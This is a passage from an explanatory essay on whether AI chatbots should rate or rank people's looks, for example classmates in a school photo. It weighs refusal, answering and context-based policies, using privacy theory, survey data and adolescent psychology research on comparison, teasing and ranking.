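Whether refusal makes things worse depends on how many users switch to a rating app and how much more harm the app does. Suppose 100 users ask a chatbot to rate someone, and a rating from an app does twice as much harm as one from the chatbot. If the chatbot answers everyone, it causes 100 units of harm. If it refuses and 30 users go to the app, the harm is 60 units. Refusal does more harm only if more than 50 users switch. Answering may also attract requests from people who would never have installed a rating app, which raises the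 threshold.

To confirm the argument, researchers would have to follow users who were refused and record how many got a score elsewhere. A developer could run a better test by refusing a random half of requests to rate adults and comparing how many people in each group later used rating apps. Researchers would also need to compare what apps and chatbots do with the photos and how often users share the results.

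The available evidence is much weaker than that. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants who thought the model had complied tended to say they were more willing to use it again, but a questionnaire doesn't show where they actually went. OpenAI expects businesses that impose overly restrictive rules to be "less competitive in an open market", but this is a prediction about commerce and is little evidence of how safe the alternatives are. The coder who built his own version of Omoggle shows that a determined person can get round a refusal, though few people would go to that trouble. We can't tell from any of this whether 5% or 80% of refused users would switch. The share is probably lower for class rankings than for single faces, because a pupil using an app that takes one or two faces at a time would have to crop and upload the faces of 30 classmates.

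Even if most refused users went elsewhere for a score, that would not settle what a widely used model should do. A shopkeeper who won't sell cigarettes to a 14-year-old has no reason to start because the shop next door does. If the most popular chatbots ranked classmates on request, they would also make the practice seem normal to pupils who had never heard of a rating app. The argument that refused users will go elsewhere is more persuasive when the user needs help. If a model won't say whether a partner's messages are controlling, the user may ask strangers on a forum, who could give worse advice and pass the messages on.

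## The case that it depends on who is scored, on what, and for whom

The third view is that a model should decide by context. Its supporters start from cases that are awkward for the other two views. Defenders of refusal have to allow for reviews of plumbers and references for job applicants, and it is hard for those who favor answering to justify a chatbot ranking 30 children by looks. Supporters of the third view need to explain which differences between requests matter.

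### Contextual integrity

The best-known explanation is the theory of contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. A doctor may properly send a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every such movement by five parameters: subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. She judges a new practice by comparing it on all five with the practice people already accept.

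| Parameter | The class photo, as the school sends it out | The ranking, as it reaches the group chat |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The 30 pupils | The same 30 pupils |
| Sender | The school | A classmate, using a chatbot |
| Recipient | The pupils' families | Other pupils, who know everyone in it |
| Type of information | What the class looked like that year | An order from best-looking to worst-looking |
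| Terms of transmission | Everyone knew about the photo and gets a copy | Nobody tells the pupils, and they cannot see who has read it |

In this scheme, consent is only one of the possible terms on which information can be passed on, alongside confidentiality, legal duty, sale and reciprocity. Voters therefore don't violate a senator's privacy by studying the senator's votes without permission, and a landlord doesn't violate a tenant's privacy by asking about the tenant's finances.

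A break with accepted practice counts against a new use of information but does not rule it out, since many new uses are good. Nissenbaum then weighs the interests of everyone affected, followed by ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and finally the purposes of the setting itself. Confidentiality, for example, protects medicine as well as the patient, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. One could argue similarly that pupils who expect classmates to rank them may skip the school photo or keep their cameras off in an online lesson.

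Nissenbaum argues that customs about raw material do not automatically cover what someone infers from it. For example, the department store Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant, and people who accept that a shop knows what they bought may still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. By the same reasoning, a defender of answering would need more than the fact that everyone in the group chat has already seen the photo. Nissenbaum adds that possible inferences may even justify tighter rules for the raw material, so schools might have grounds to share class photos less freely now that a chatbot can rank the faces in them.

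Nissenbaum gives little weight to the difference between inferring a fact about someone, such as a pregnancy, and assigning them a place in a ranking of looks, which is not a fact. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, invented the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. She thinks such a label raises much the same privacy concerns as an inference that someone has heart disease, because both sort people for different treatment. A ranking of looks also sorts people for different treatment.

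Contextual integrity is less helpful for judging bad customs. Nissenbaum gives established practices the benefit of the doubt, and these could include pupils ranking each other's looks, which they have done for generations. She concedes that critics may say customs survive because they suit the powerful, and she relies on weighing interests, values and purposes to expose such cases. The setting is also unclear when one chatbot handles homework, holiday plans and a class photo in an afternoon. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), scholars disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for AI agents, partly because the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance.

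### What a score would have to justify

Nissenbaum's parameters show what to compare, but they say little about how sound a score must be. Two Oxford researchers, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed a new right in European data protection law that would address this. It is a proposal, not law. Before drawing "high-risk inferences" about people at scale, an organisation would have to explain three things:

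- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision at hand;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or if it is hard to verify and used for an important decision, such as whom to hire. Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring. Lenders had to use sound methods and relevant data, and could not use an address alone to predict that someone would default.

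A ranking of classmates by looks would qualify as high-risk because it can harm a pupil's reputation. Its developer might be able to show that the ranking is fairly reliable, since Dolan found that general chatbots order faces rather well. But a school photo taken as a souvenir is a poor basis for a contest, and pupils' looks are not relevant to the purpose of amusing a group chat. Better accuracy would fix neither problem. For job applications, the basis and purpose are fine because applicants send in CVs for an employer to assess, but the employer would have to show that the scores are related to who can do the job.

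Wachter and Mittelstadt would also let people contest an inference afterwards. Someone wrongly listed as a tenant can prove that they own their home. But if a bank predicts that someone will default within five years, they cannot disprove it and can only argue that the bank used irrelevant or incomplete data. Even after a challenge, the organisation could keep its view. A right to contest therefore helps least when a score is mostly opinion, as with the pupil in thirtieth place, who has no document that would disprove the ranking.

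### What people think AI may infer from a face

Two large surveys asked people without expertise in AI which inferences from faces they would accept. *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,745 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks whose workers have labelled many of the images used to train AI. Half read about a company that analysed social media users' portraits to choose advertisements, and the rest read about one that analysed applicants' photos to help decide whom to hire. Participants then rated eight inferences from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree) and explained each rating in writing.

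Participants rejected inferences about character and ability in both settings. The average for "likable" was 5.04 in advertising and 5.16 in hiring, and the results for "trustworthy" and "intelligent" also barely depended on the setting. The average for skin colour, however, rose from 2.88 in advertising to 4.19 in hiring, just past neutral towards rejection. It made no difference whether the researchers asked if an inference was "fair", "reasonable" or one of four similar words, which suggests that participants had fairly settled views.

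Some of their reasons were about evidence, and others were about whether the inference would be useful or harmful. About three-quarters of those who rejected the character and ability inferences wrote that AI cannot tell such things from a face, and one expected results "no better than a random guess". Those who rejected inferring skin colour in hiring mostly said that skin colour was irrelevant to the job or that inferring it would lead to discrimination.

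In *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) put similar scenarios to 4,468 adults in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States, this time including "beautiful". People in all four countries again tended to oppose inferring intelligence and trustworthiness, with averages around 5, which means "rather disagree". Views on inferring beauty varied widely within and between countries, averaging 4.2 in advertising and 4.5 in hiring. The usual objection was that beauty is subjective, and one participant said a score would reflect only "the programmers view of beauty". Overall, 53% of the arguments from Kenya were positive, compared with 31% of those from Japan.

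These results support a rule against reading character from faces much better than a rule against rating looks. They also don't cover the class photo case, because both surveys concerned companies choosing advertisements or employees, not people rating acquaintances for fun, and Ullstein and colleagues excluded anyone under 18.

Among participants who accepted character and ability inferences in hiring, 55% defended them as relevant to the job. This should worry anyone who wants models to decide by context because, as Engelmann and colleagues point out, needing to know whether someone is trustworthy does not make trustworthiness any more visible in a face. A model should therefore first check whether the material could support the score at all, since no purpose or audience can make the score acceptable if it could not.

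### The factors that matter

For scores that pass this test, six factors matter most. Two concern the person being scored. Age matters because children are more easily hurt and have seldom chosen a public role. Whether the person is a public figure matters because people who seek office or fame invite some kinds of judgment.

The next factor is the type of information. Scoring people's conduct or work is usually fairer than scoring their bodies, because people choose much of what they do and can change it. A driver with a low rating can slow down, but a chatbot should not encourage most of what a pupil could do about a low rating for looks. The audience also matters, because a tenant choosing a flatmate needs an assessment but 25 people in a group chat do not.

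The last two factors, whether the person knows the criteria and whether they can appeal, are terms of transmission. Both matter most when the score affects something important, such as a job or a school mark. They matter less when a voter privately grades a senator, who can respond to criticism through a press office. Because the importance of each factor varies, a model can't simply count how many favour a request. If the person is a child and the question is about their body, the model should refuse, regardless of the other four factors.

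"Public person" is the hardest of the six to define, as Google found when it built a tool to help media companies identify celebrities in their footage. The review it commissioned from the consultancy BSR, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), found no consensus on what a celebrity is and warned that children could end up in the database, deliberately or by accident. BSR recommended including only people who had "actively and deliberately sought a role in public life". Google decided to include people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of media attention, and planned to let them opt out.

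Even these careful definitions give odd results. A senator clearly meets BSR's test but might fail Google's, since a senator's profession is making laws. A 14-year-old television actor might pass both. BSR also noted that celebrities can face harassment on a far larger scale than most private people, so harm still matters when the person is famous. Google could settle its list of names before launch, whereas a chatbot may have only a photo of a stranger and a user's claim that the stranger is famous.

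Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity rejects a simple division between public and private, which narrows the problem. A model can check whether a score concerns what the person does in public, without deciding whether they are a public figure in general. A senator's votes meet this test, but their appearance doesn't. A film star's looks are a borderline case, since they are partly why studios cast the star.

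### Eight requests

The table applies each view, in its plainest form, to eight requests.

| Request | Refuse by default | Answer | Decide by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the user's own selfie | Rate it, because the user agreed | Rate it | Rate an adult; if the user seems young, comment only on the photo |
| Rate a friend who agreed | Rate the friend, if the agreement is real | Rate the friend | Rate an adult friend, but not for an audience |
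| Rank classmates by looks | Refuse | Rank them | Refuse, and offer other help with the photo |
| Rate a celebrity's looks | Refuse, perhaps with an exception for film stars | Rate the celebrity | Estimate the general opinion of an adult star; refuse for a child |
| Grade a senator's voting record | Grade it, because public office justifies an exception | Grade it | Grade it, and state the criteria |
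| Rank job applicants' CVs | Refuse unless applicants knew that AI would assess them | Rank them | Rank them on the advertised requirements, if a person decides and hears appeals |
| Rate an ex-partner's trustworthiness | Refuse | Give a score | Refuse if given a photo; if given messages, discuss the conduct in them without a score |
| Mark a pupil's essay | Mark it if the pupil agreed to this | Mark it | Mark it for the pupil, or for a teacher with a known scheme; refuse to help a classmate mock the writer |

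Under all three views, an AI may grade the senator and rate the adult's selfie, so the dispute is narrower than it first seems. Many people who defend answering such requests would also hesitate to have an AI score the classmates.

The essay example best supports the third view. The teacher's request and the mocking classmate's differ only in recipient and terms, so a rule based only on the person scored or the type of information would treat them alike.

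The friend's case shows that consent may cover very little. Someone who agrees to be rated over coffee has not agreed to have the rating posted. And users can consent only for themselves. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who never agreed to the analysis.

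The ex-partner is the hardest case. A photo is no evidence of trustworthiness, and messages are evidence from only one side of a relationship. Yet someone deciding whether to let an ex-partner back into the house has a serious reason to ask. A model can identify, for example, four promises to repay a loan, each followed by a new excuse. The user can check that against the messages, unlike a trust score of 3 out of 10.

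### Answers between a score and a refusal

Several of these answers are neither a score nor a flat refusal. Research on other kinds of private information takes a similar approach. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) considers users who ask where someone took a picture. A precise answer may be fine for a landmark, but a model should be vaguer about a private home because the exact location could reveal something the owner never meant to disclose. *Say Something Else* (2026) describes the task more generally as satisfying the recipient while disclosing no more than necessary.

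When a user asks a model to rate someone, the model can often describe the person instead. For example, it can describe the man in a photo as having short grey hair and laughing, and leave the judgment to the user. This will not satisfy some users, such as a blind woman who wants to know whether her date is handsome.

A model can also comment on the photograph instead of the person, for example that the window behind the group has left the back row in shadow, or that the second of two selfies is sharper. Such comments can help someone choose a profile picture without rating anyone's looks. The model could help the pupil with the class photo brighten it or write a caption. It should still say plainly that it will not rank the class, or the pupil may think it misunderstood and keep rephrasing the request.

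Asking about the purpose works best when the model needs the answer to do the task. If someone uploads 40 CVs, "What does the job require?" is a natural reply that a recruiter can readily answer, whereas "Why do you want to know?" sounds like an accusation. Current models may need training to ask such questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification unprompted. Those were factual questions, so models might behave differently when asked to rate a person.

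### What a model cannot check

The obvious objection is that a chatbot cannot verify any of this. A user can say that the friend agreed, that everyone in the picture is 19 or that the ranking is for a school play. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to Nissenbaum's method, tells analysts to identify the social setting first, but one photo and one sentence may not reveal it. Age assurance (estimating or checking a user's age) would not solve this, because it applies to the person asking, not the people in the picture.

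Models also make mistakes when the setting is clear. In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 97 written scenarios about information that involves several people, such as group photos and shared chats. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to more than one person, but five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing it would be appropriate. The correct answer on that question was always that sharing was inappropriate, so a model that objected to everything would have got full marks. The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so newer ones may do better. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) tested both appropriate and inappropriate sharing by having language models play people with private information in simulated conversations. The models shared it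 with those who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with some who were not.

Defenders of the third view can reply that a model can act sensibly without certainty. Let *p* be the chance that the model ought to refuse a request, *h* the harm of answering such a request, and *b* the harm of refusing a legitimate one. Answering does less expected harm than refusing when *p* × *h* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *b*, or when *p* is below *b* / (*b* + *h*). If wrongly ranking a class is nine times as bad as wrongly turning away a drama teacher, the model should rank the class only if the chance of a bad request is under 10%. If wrongly refusing someone frightened of a partner is nine times as bad as wrongly discussing that partner's messages, the model should help unless that chance exceeds 90%. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but rough estimates are enough to separate the two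 cases. A partial answer also reduces the harm of both mistakes.

A model can also detect much of what matters from the request itself, such as whether the user wants a ranking, whether it concerns looks and whether the faces seem young. None of this depends on the user's honesty. Some developers can check the rest outside the conversation. Google planned to sell its celebrity tool only to approved customers in entertainment, media and sport who declared an acceptable use, although BSR warned that Google would have limited insight into how they then used it.

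The reply is weakest when the user shares a photo of one adult and says that person consented. The claim will sometimes be false, but one private rating of an adult's looks usually does little harm, so it is reasonable for a model to accept it. The claim is hardly believable for a class photo, because the user would have needed agreement from everyone in it, including anyone who expected to be ranked last.

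## What research on appearance and comparison shows about adolescents

How cautious an AI model should be about ranking the pupils in a class photo depends on how much the ranking would hurt them, and nobody seems to have measured that directly. The psychologist Dawn Branley-Bell has warned that people who already worry about their looks might respond to a low AI score by eating very little or exercising too much. The Korea Times reported her warning with the caveats that eating disorders have many causes and that no direct research yet shows that AI beauty ratings cause such behaviour.

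But researchers have studied experiences that resemble being scored. Some have asked people how often they compare their looks with others', or how often classmates tease them. Others have run experiments that put teenagers at the bottom of a visible ranking, though not a ranking of looks. A few studies deal with judgments of people's faces.

### How a ranking might hurt

Two psychological theories explain why a ranking might hurt, and they differ about who is at risk.

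Social comparison means judging oneself against other people. The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people want to know how good their opinions and abilities are, and that they compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. Later researchers applied his theory to looks, which have no objective measure. Comparing oneself with someone who seems better off is called upward comparison, and with someone who seems worse off, downward comparison. Upward comparison can inspire people as well as make them feel inferior, according to PsyPost.

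Pupils normally have some control over whom they compare themselves with. A boy who feels bad about his skin can avoid looking at the classmate with the clearest face, or take comfort from someone with worse acne. A full ranking of a class of 30 takes that control away because it shows him where he stands against all 29 classmates, and if he is last, he has nobody below him to take comfort from.

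In their objectification theory, published in 1997, Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts argued that girls learn to see their own bodies as an observer would because people look at and judge women's bodies. They called this self-objectification. They thought the constant monitoring produces shame and anxiety and can contribute to depression and eating disorders.

Girls report more of this monitoring than boys. In the survey behind *The Role of Body Image Factors in Swedish Adolescents’ Sexting Behaviors*, 791 girls scored much higher on it than 772 boys, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.85. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *The Relationship between Self-objectification and Adolescent Appearance Anxiety* notes that media ideals make adolescent boys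 anxious about their looks too, though less so than girls.

Comparison theory implies that a ranking hurts pupils near the bottom and may please those near the top. Under objectification theory, even the girl in first place may suffer, because being ranked leads her to monitor her appearance and worry about losing her position. If that is right, a chatbot cannot make its ratings harmless by giving every pupil an 8.

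### Why adolescents may be hurt more

Puberty changes pupils' bodies quickly and at different ages, so a class of 13-year-olds includes some who look like children and others who could pass for 17. Ranking them by looks therefore partly reflects who matured first.

Adolescents also care a great deal about their standing among their peers. Lee, Jamieson and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Fewer “Likes” Than Others on Social Media Elicits Emotional Distress*, start from a theory that signs of peer status provoke especially strong emotions at this age. Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions* saw many likes as a symbol of popularity, and getting more than last time as a sign that they were becoming more popular. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes adolescence as a time when people are more sensitive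 to both reward and rejection.

People with body dysmorphic disorder are preoccupied with flaws in their looks that others barely notice. *Body Dysmorphic Disorder in the Digital Age* puts its typical onset between the ages of 12 and 16, and estimates that it affects 1.8% of adolescent girls and 0.3% of boys. At those rates, three classes of 15 girls and 15 boys each would contain about one pupil with the disorder. Someone who uploads a class photo is unlikely to know whether anyone in it has the disorder.

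Experiments with pictures also suggest that age matters. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* combined studies in which some people saw thin models while others saw objects or larger models. Those who saw thin models viewed their own bodies more negatively than the others did, and the effect was stronger in people under 19.

### People who compare themselves more

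People who often compare their looks with others' tend to have a more negative view of their own bodies or looks, as measured by questionnaire. Myers and Crowther found this link by combining 156 studies in *Social comparison as a predictor of body dissatisfaction* (2009). The link was stronger in women than in men and at younger ages. It did not depend on whom people compared themselves with.

Newer analyses have found similar results. *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns* (Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies with 55,440 participants and found a correlation of 0.454 between comparing oneself with others online and concerns about one's body. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with the other, here about 21%. The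 correlation with symptoms of eating disorders was 0.36. *Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026) covers 305 studies and 126,702 people, and its average result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41. The link was stronger for upward comparison, in which people compare themselves with those they see as better off. The pupil in thirtieth place can only compare upward.

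These correlations are strong by the standards of psychology, but they do not show that comparison causes dissatisfaction. A girl who already dislikes her looks may compare herself with others more often. Studies that follow people over time show which came first, and *The longitudinal associations between appearance-focused social network site use and body dissatisfaction* cites research in which comparing looks on Facebook predicted later body dissatisfaction. Experiments provide stronger evidence of causation, and PsyPost reports an analysis of randomised experiments in which upward comparison on social media harmed body image, self-esteem and wellbeing. Comparison therefore probably causes some dissatisfaction, at least for a short time, but most experiments of this kind have tested young women, and very few have tested adolescents.

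Research is less clear on whether comparing oneself with classmates is worse than comparing oneself with strangers. *The Relationships among Self-Worth Contingency on Others’ Approval, Appearance Comparisons on Facebook* cites evidence that women judge their bodies more harshly after comparing themselves with attractive peers than with advertising models. But in *Appearance comparisons and body image in women's everyday lives*, Fardouly and Vartanian (2015) questioned 150 female students five times a day for five days and found that they felt less dissatisfied with their bodies after comparing themselves with people they met in person, their most frequent comparison, than with people on social media. A class ranking on a phone involves both classmates and a screen, so we can't infer much about it from either finding.

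### When classmates pass judgment

All of these studies concern people who do their own comparing. Teasing is closer to being ranked, because other people make the judgment and the target hears it. Menzel, Schaefer and colleagues (2009), in *Appearance-Related Teasing, Body Dissatisfaction, and Disordered Eating*, combined studies of how teasing relates to body image and eating:

| Teasing about | Related to | Average effect size | Participants |
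|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Body dissatisfaction | 0.39 | 10,618 |
| Appearance | Body dissatisfaction | 0.32 | 7,190 |
| Weight | Restricting food | 0.35 | 4,792 |
| Weight | Bulimic behaviour | 0.36 | 5,091 |

Menzel and colleagues call the link with weight teasing moderate, and the other links are of similar size. The results are relevant to the class photo because classmates could easily use a ranking to tease someone, for example with the nickname "Thirtieth".

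But the link has other possible explanations. Pupils who are unhappy with their looks may remember more teasing, or hear neutral remarks as insults. Heavier pupils may be teased more about their weight and also be unhappy with it for other reasons, such as comments from doctors or parents. An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would be unethical to assign pupils at random to be teased about their weight. Teasing also tends to go on for months, whereas a class may forget a ranking within days.

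### Last out of twelve

The best experimental evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found an acceptable way to put adolescents at the bottom of a ranking. They told 613 pupils, average age 14, that they were testing a program for getting to know people. Each pupil chose a cartoon avatar, wrote a few lines about themselves, and then spent three minutes reading the profiles of 11 other people, who could "like" one another's profiles. The 11 others were really computer scripts. The software randomly gave each pupil two likes or nine, and an on-screen board ranked everyone by likes as they came in. Pupils with two likes finished last of 12, while those with nine finished second. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 579 pupils at four high schools.

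| Reaction | Difference between last and second place, first experiment (*d*) | Repeat (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling rejected | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Stress, sadness and anxiety | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Negative thoughts about oneself | 0.57 | 0.33 |

A *d* of 0.84 means roughly that, in a randomly chosen pair with one pupil from each group, the one who came last would feel more rejected about 72% of the time. For a *d* of 0.37, the figure is about 60%. The pupils who came last were only shown on a board to have fewer likes than everyone else; nobody insulted them or clicked a "dislike" button.

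The effect on feelings of rejection is large, but the pupils who came last did not, on average, agree that they felt rejected. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.51 in the first experiment and 3.79 in the repeat, both slightly below the neutral point of 4, although their answers varied widely. The experiments also had no group without a ranking, so part of the difference may come from the pleasure of coming second rather than the pain of coming last.

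In the repeat experiment, bullied pupils reacted more strongly to coming last on all three measures. Pupils had reported how often others had hit them, threatened them, left them out or spread rumours about them in the past two weeks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (a few times a week). Coming last raised the feeling of rejection by an estimated 1.24 points among pupils who reported none of this, and by an estimated 3.22 points among those with a bullying score of 3. The larger figure is uncertain because few pupils were bullied that badly (the average score was 1.30). The finding matters for a ranking of looks because the pupils at the bottom may well be the ones whom others already tease about their looks.

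Lee and colleagues found no sign that pupils who already expected a low place were less affected by seeing it confirmed. They had asked pupils beforehand whether they expected everyone to like them, and the answers made no difference to how strongly pupils reacted.

Eight months after the first experiment, the researchers found no lasting effects on self-esteem or stress in a subsample of 145 pupils. But they had told every pupil straight after the task that the feedback was not real, which nobody can truthfully tell a pupil whose classmates have passed round a real ranking. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence that a real ranking does no lasting harm.

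In the same follow-up, among pupils who had received few likes, those who felt most rejected later had larger increases in symptoms of depression. These pupils had also reacted more strongly to bad days in a diary study, so the task seems to have picked out adolescents who generally take rejection hard, and probably did not cause the increases. Developers should worry most about these adolescents, but a model cannot identify them from a photo.

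Older participants react similarly. Simply Psychology's *Fewer Likes on Social Media Linked to Lower Self-Esteem in Young Adults* describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Xiao and others in which young adults who received fewer likes than their peers reported lower self-esteem and fewer positive emotions.

A class ranking would differ from Lee's task in several ways. The pupils sat behind dividers or screen filters, so their real classmates could not see how they ranked. The other players seemed to be strangers, who responded to a cartoon and a paragraph about hobbies. Omoggle, which matches strangers on video, is more like the task, but it judges their real faces.

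### Boys, looksmaxxing and AI face ratings

Research on AI judgments of faces has barely begun. Agrawal, Kondai and Vemuri (2025), in *Psychological Effect of AI driven marketing tools for beauty/facial feature enhancement*, studied people who used Qoves, a commercial tool that analyses a face and recommends improvements. One group of 75 people, with an average age of 23, used a 2021 version that pointed out flaws bluntly. Another group of 51, with an average age of 20, used a 2024 version that called flaws "concerns". The researchers concluded that people felt worse after the gentler version.

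The study cannot establish whether developers can fix a rating by softening its wording. The two groups differed in age and used the tool three years apart, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to a version. No group went without the tool, so the results also do not show whether either version made people feel worse than they would have otherwise.

Two other experiments tested whether artificial images can do harm. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood*, reports that photos of AI-generated influencers may harm women's body image about as much as photos of real ones. More than 300 adult women took part. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which 187 adults applied a face-slimming filter to their own face, watched someone else use one, or used a filter that only changed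 colours. Comparing themselves with their own slimmed faces seemed to harm participants more than comparing themselves with other people's filtered faces. An app that shows users what to fix also encourages them to compare themselves with a better-looking version of themselves. The participants in both experiments were all adults, and none received a score.

The most relevant research on boys concerns looksmaxxing, whose followers are largely teenage boys and young men, according to PBS's *Looksmaxxing may point to deeper body image issues in young men* (2026). *When Help Is Harm* (2025), a study led by the sociologist Michael Halpin, analysed 8,072 comments from a looksmaxxing forum with six million visitors a month. Users post photos of themselves and ask others to find the flaws, according to Dalhousie University's *Increasingly popular 'looksmaxxing' sites can harm rather than help young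 men* (2025). Commenters criticised brow ridges and uneven faces and recommended drastic changes such as leg-lengthening surgery. They treated some users as failed men and encouraged them to harm themselves.

This is the closest the research comes to studying boys whose faces are judged in front of other boys. It shows how cruel the judges can be, but not how much damage they do, because Halpin's team studied comments and didn't track the users' health. Some users may have joined because they were already distressed. Human commenters also urged users to harm themselves, which a mainstream chatbot is unlikely to do when it gives someone a 4.

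However, Emily Hemendinger, who treats eating disorders and anxiety, told CU Anschutz that some young people upload a picture and ask an AI to "rate me really harshly". She says that young people who believe their looks determine their worth may avoid their friends or stay at home. She advises parents not to argue with such beliefs by telling a teenager how handsome he is. If she is right, a chatbot that gives an anxious boy a generous 8 out of 10 may not reassure him. These are a clinician's observations, and the young people she sees are not typical.

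Boys' unhappiness with their looks may be easy to miss. *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media* acknowledges that its questionnaire did not measure concern about muscles, which matters a great deal to boys, so it may have underestimated their dissatisfaction. *Young men steadily catch up to young women in online appearance anxiety* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that followed young people over several years and found the gap between the sexes closing. In Lee's first experiment, girls felt more rejected than boys overall, but coming last affected both about equally. Little evidence would support a model's refusing to rank girls while agreeing to rank boys.

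### Learning a score, seeing a ranking and being ranked in public

A pupil can encounter a class ranking in different ways, and the evidence for each is different. A girl might learn her own score in private, see how other pupils ranked without being ranked herself, or know that the whole group chat has seen her place.

| What happens | Closest experiments | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil learns her own score in private | None that isolates this in adolescents | Scores for looks |
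| The pupil sees how others rank | Experiments with pictures of attractive people | Rankings and, in most cases, adolescents |
| Other people see the pupil's place | Lee and colleagues | Looks, and real classmates |

Among adolescents, only public ranking has much experimental evidence of harm, and that evidence does not separate its effects from those of private scoring. Pupils in Lee's experiments learned their rank and knew that the other players could see it too, so the results cannot show which of the two hurt. Hiding the ranking from the other players in half of the trials would help to separate them. This matters to developers because a face-rating app that shows a score only to the user avoids public ranking, while one that makes shareable score cards does not.

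None of these experiments covers a pupil who never learns about the ranking. Such a pupil cannot feel rejected by it or compare themselves with anyone because of it. Any harm would have to come from how classmates treat them, so the research on teasing matters here even though it is less rigorous. It is not known whether seeing a ranking changes how pupils treat the one who came last, so the case for refusal for this pupil has to rely on plausible guesses about classmates or on the argument that ranking people by looks is disrespectful.

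### What the sceptics get right

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that screens are ruining teenagers' body image. *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between social media use* combined 63 samples with 36,552 people and found a correlation of only 0.169 between social media use and disturbed body image, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. Ferguson, Winegard and Winegard (2011), in *Who Is the Fairest One of All?*, likewise note that analyses of media images find only small effects, and that the relation between body dissatisfaction and eating disorders may be more complicated than people often assume.

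Cause and effect may also run the other way. HealthDay's *Too Much Social Media Could Raise Risk for Eating Disorders* quotes a researcher whose review found links between social media and eating problems, but who accepted that it is still unclear which comes first. In a national survey that Lee and colleagues cite, 71% of adolescents with raised symptoms of depression said they had posted things that got hardly any likes or comments, compared with 43% of those without. Being ignored may have made some of them depressed, but depressed teenagers may also have fewer friends to like their posts, or may be more likely to remember the posts that were ignored.

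These objections weaken general claims about social media much more than they weaken the case against ranking a class by looks. Time on social media includes watching football clips and reading messages from cousins, so a weak average link is little evidence about the effect of coming last in such a ranking. Ferguson and colleagues also complain that researchers have paid too little attention to peers and competition among them, and a class ranking is a competition among peers.

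A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a ranking makes three pupils in a class of 30 much more unhappy, each by one standard deviation, and does not affect the other 27. The class average falls by only 0.1 standard deviations, which most researchers would call trivial. Teenagers seem to differ in how badly comparison affects them. *Exploring adolescents’ perspectives on social media and mental health and well-being*, a review of interview studies, reports that those who were already anxious suffered most when they got fewer likes than their peers. It would be wrong to tell parents that a ranking will harm the average pupil, but a developer also has to consider the pupils who react worst.

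### How far the evidence carries over to AI scores

Lee's two experiments, which involved almost 1,200 pupils and gave similar results, make it likely that a low place in a ranking of looks would upset many adolescents, at least for a while, if they knew that others had seen it. Such a ranking might well hurt more than a ranking of paragraphs written in a few minutes, because most teenagers probably care more about their faces.

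The difference the AI makes is less clear. Pupils in the experiments believed that other people had passed them over. A chatbot is not a classmate and cannot leave anyone out, so a pupil may find its score easier to dismiss. But a score of 4 out of 10 is harder to explain away than a shortage of likes, especially if Branley-Bell is right that people take such numbers for objective findings. Lee and colleagues point out that a teenager can put a shortage of likes down to others being busy or distracted, and suggest that bullied pupils react badly because they blame themselves instead.

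This uncertainty matters most when a pupil asks an AI about their own photo and tells nobody. It matters much less if a classmate asked for the ranking of the class photo and the group chat laughed at it, because the pupil in last place then has real people to feel rejected by, whatever produced the numbers. The evidence from likes is therefore a better guide to a ranking that circulates than to a private score, even though most face-rating apps sell private scores.

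Research on comparison and teasing makes it plausible that AI scores could cause eating disorders or depression, particularly in adolescents who are already struggling, but it does not show that they do. Most of the evidence is correlational, and the experiments measured feelings within minutes of the task. A developer can reasonably refuse to rank a class because the ranking is likely to distress some pupils, but should not claim to know that it would make them ill.

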